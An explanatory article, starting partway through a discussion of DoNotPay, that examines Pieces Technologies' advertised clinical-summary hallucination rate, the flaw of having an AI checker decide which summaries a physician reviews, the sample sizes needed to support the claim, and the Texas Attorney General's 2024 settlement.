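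The FTC compared the service with a human lawyer because DoNotPay had advertised that comparison. It did not ask whether subscribers would have got a better letter from ChatGPT, which DoNotPay was partly using. Based on the complaint, they might well have, since a person can give ChatGPT all the facts of an assault and ask follow-up questions. If so, the wrapper took away something useful, but nobody appears to have tested this.

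### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and drafts notes for their records. Unlike DoNotPay, it had a testing process and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over claims like this one in September 2024, and said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time.

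Healthcare Dive reports the company's account of how its system worked. It picked summaries at random, and a second AI looked for possible severe hallucinations by comparing them with the medical record. A physician then reviewed the summaries that this AI had flagged. The weak point is that the physician saw only what the AI had caught. If the AI caught a share d of the severe hallucinations, then

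true rate = measured rate / d

and an AI that missed half of them would make the product look twice as safe as it was. To estimate d, physicians would also have to review a sample of the summaries that the AI had passed.

The claimed rate would also take a great deal of evidence to support. Even with a perfect check, a company would need to examine about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe hallucination before it could rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence:

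(1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This assumes the rate is per summary. If it is per statement, the company would need fewer summaries, but a hospital reading the advertisement would have to know that a summary with 50 statements carries about 50 times the stated risk.

The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It said that the industry had no standard way of classifying such errors and that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products. The attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated, and the published accounts give no corrected rate. The settlement therefore does not establish that the software was unsafe, or how often it was wrong.

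Pieces paid no penalty in the settlement. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), if Pieces advertises an accuracy figure in the next five years, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about its products' known limits and about uses that could harm patients. A hospital given the definition and method could at least tell whether a number like one in 100,000 refers to summaries or statements, and who looked for the errors.
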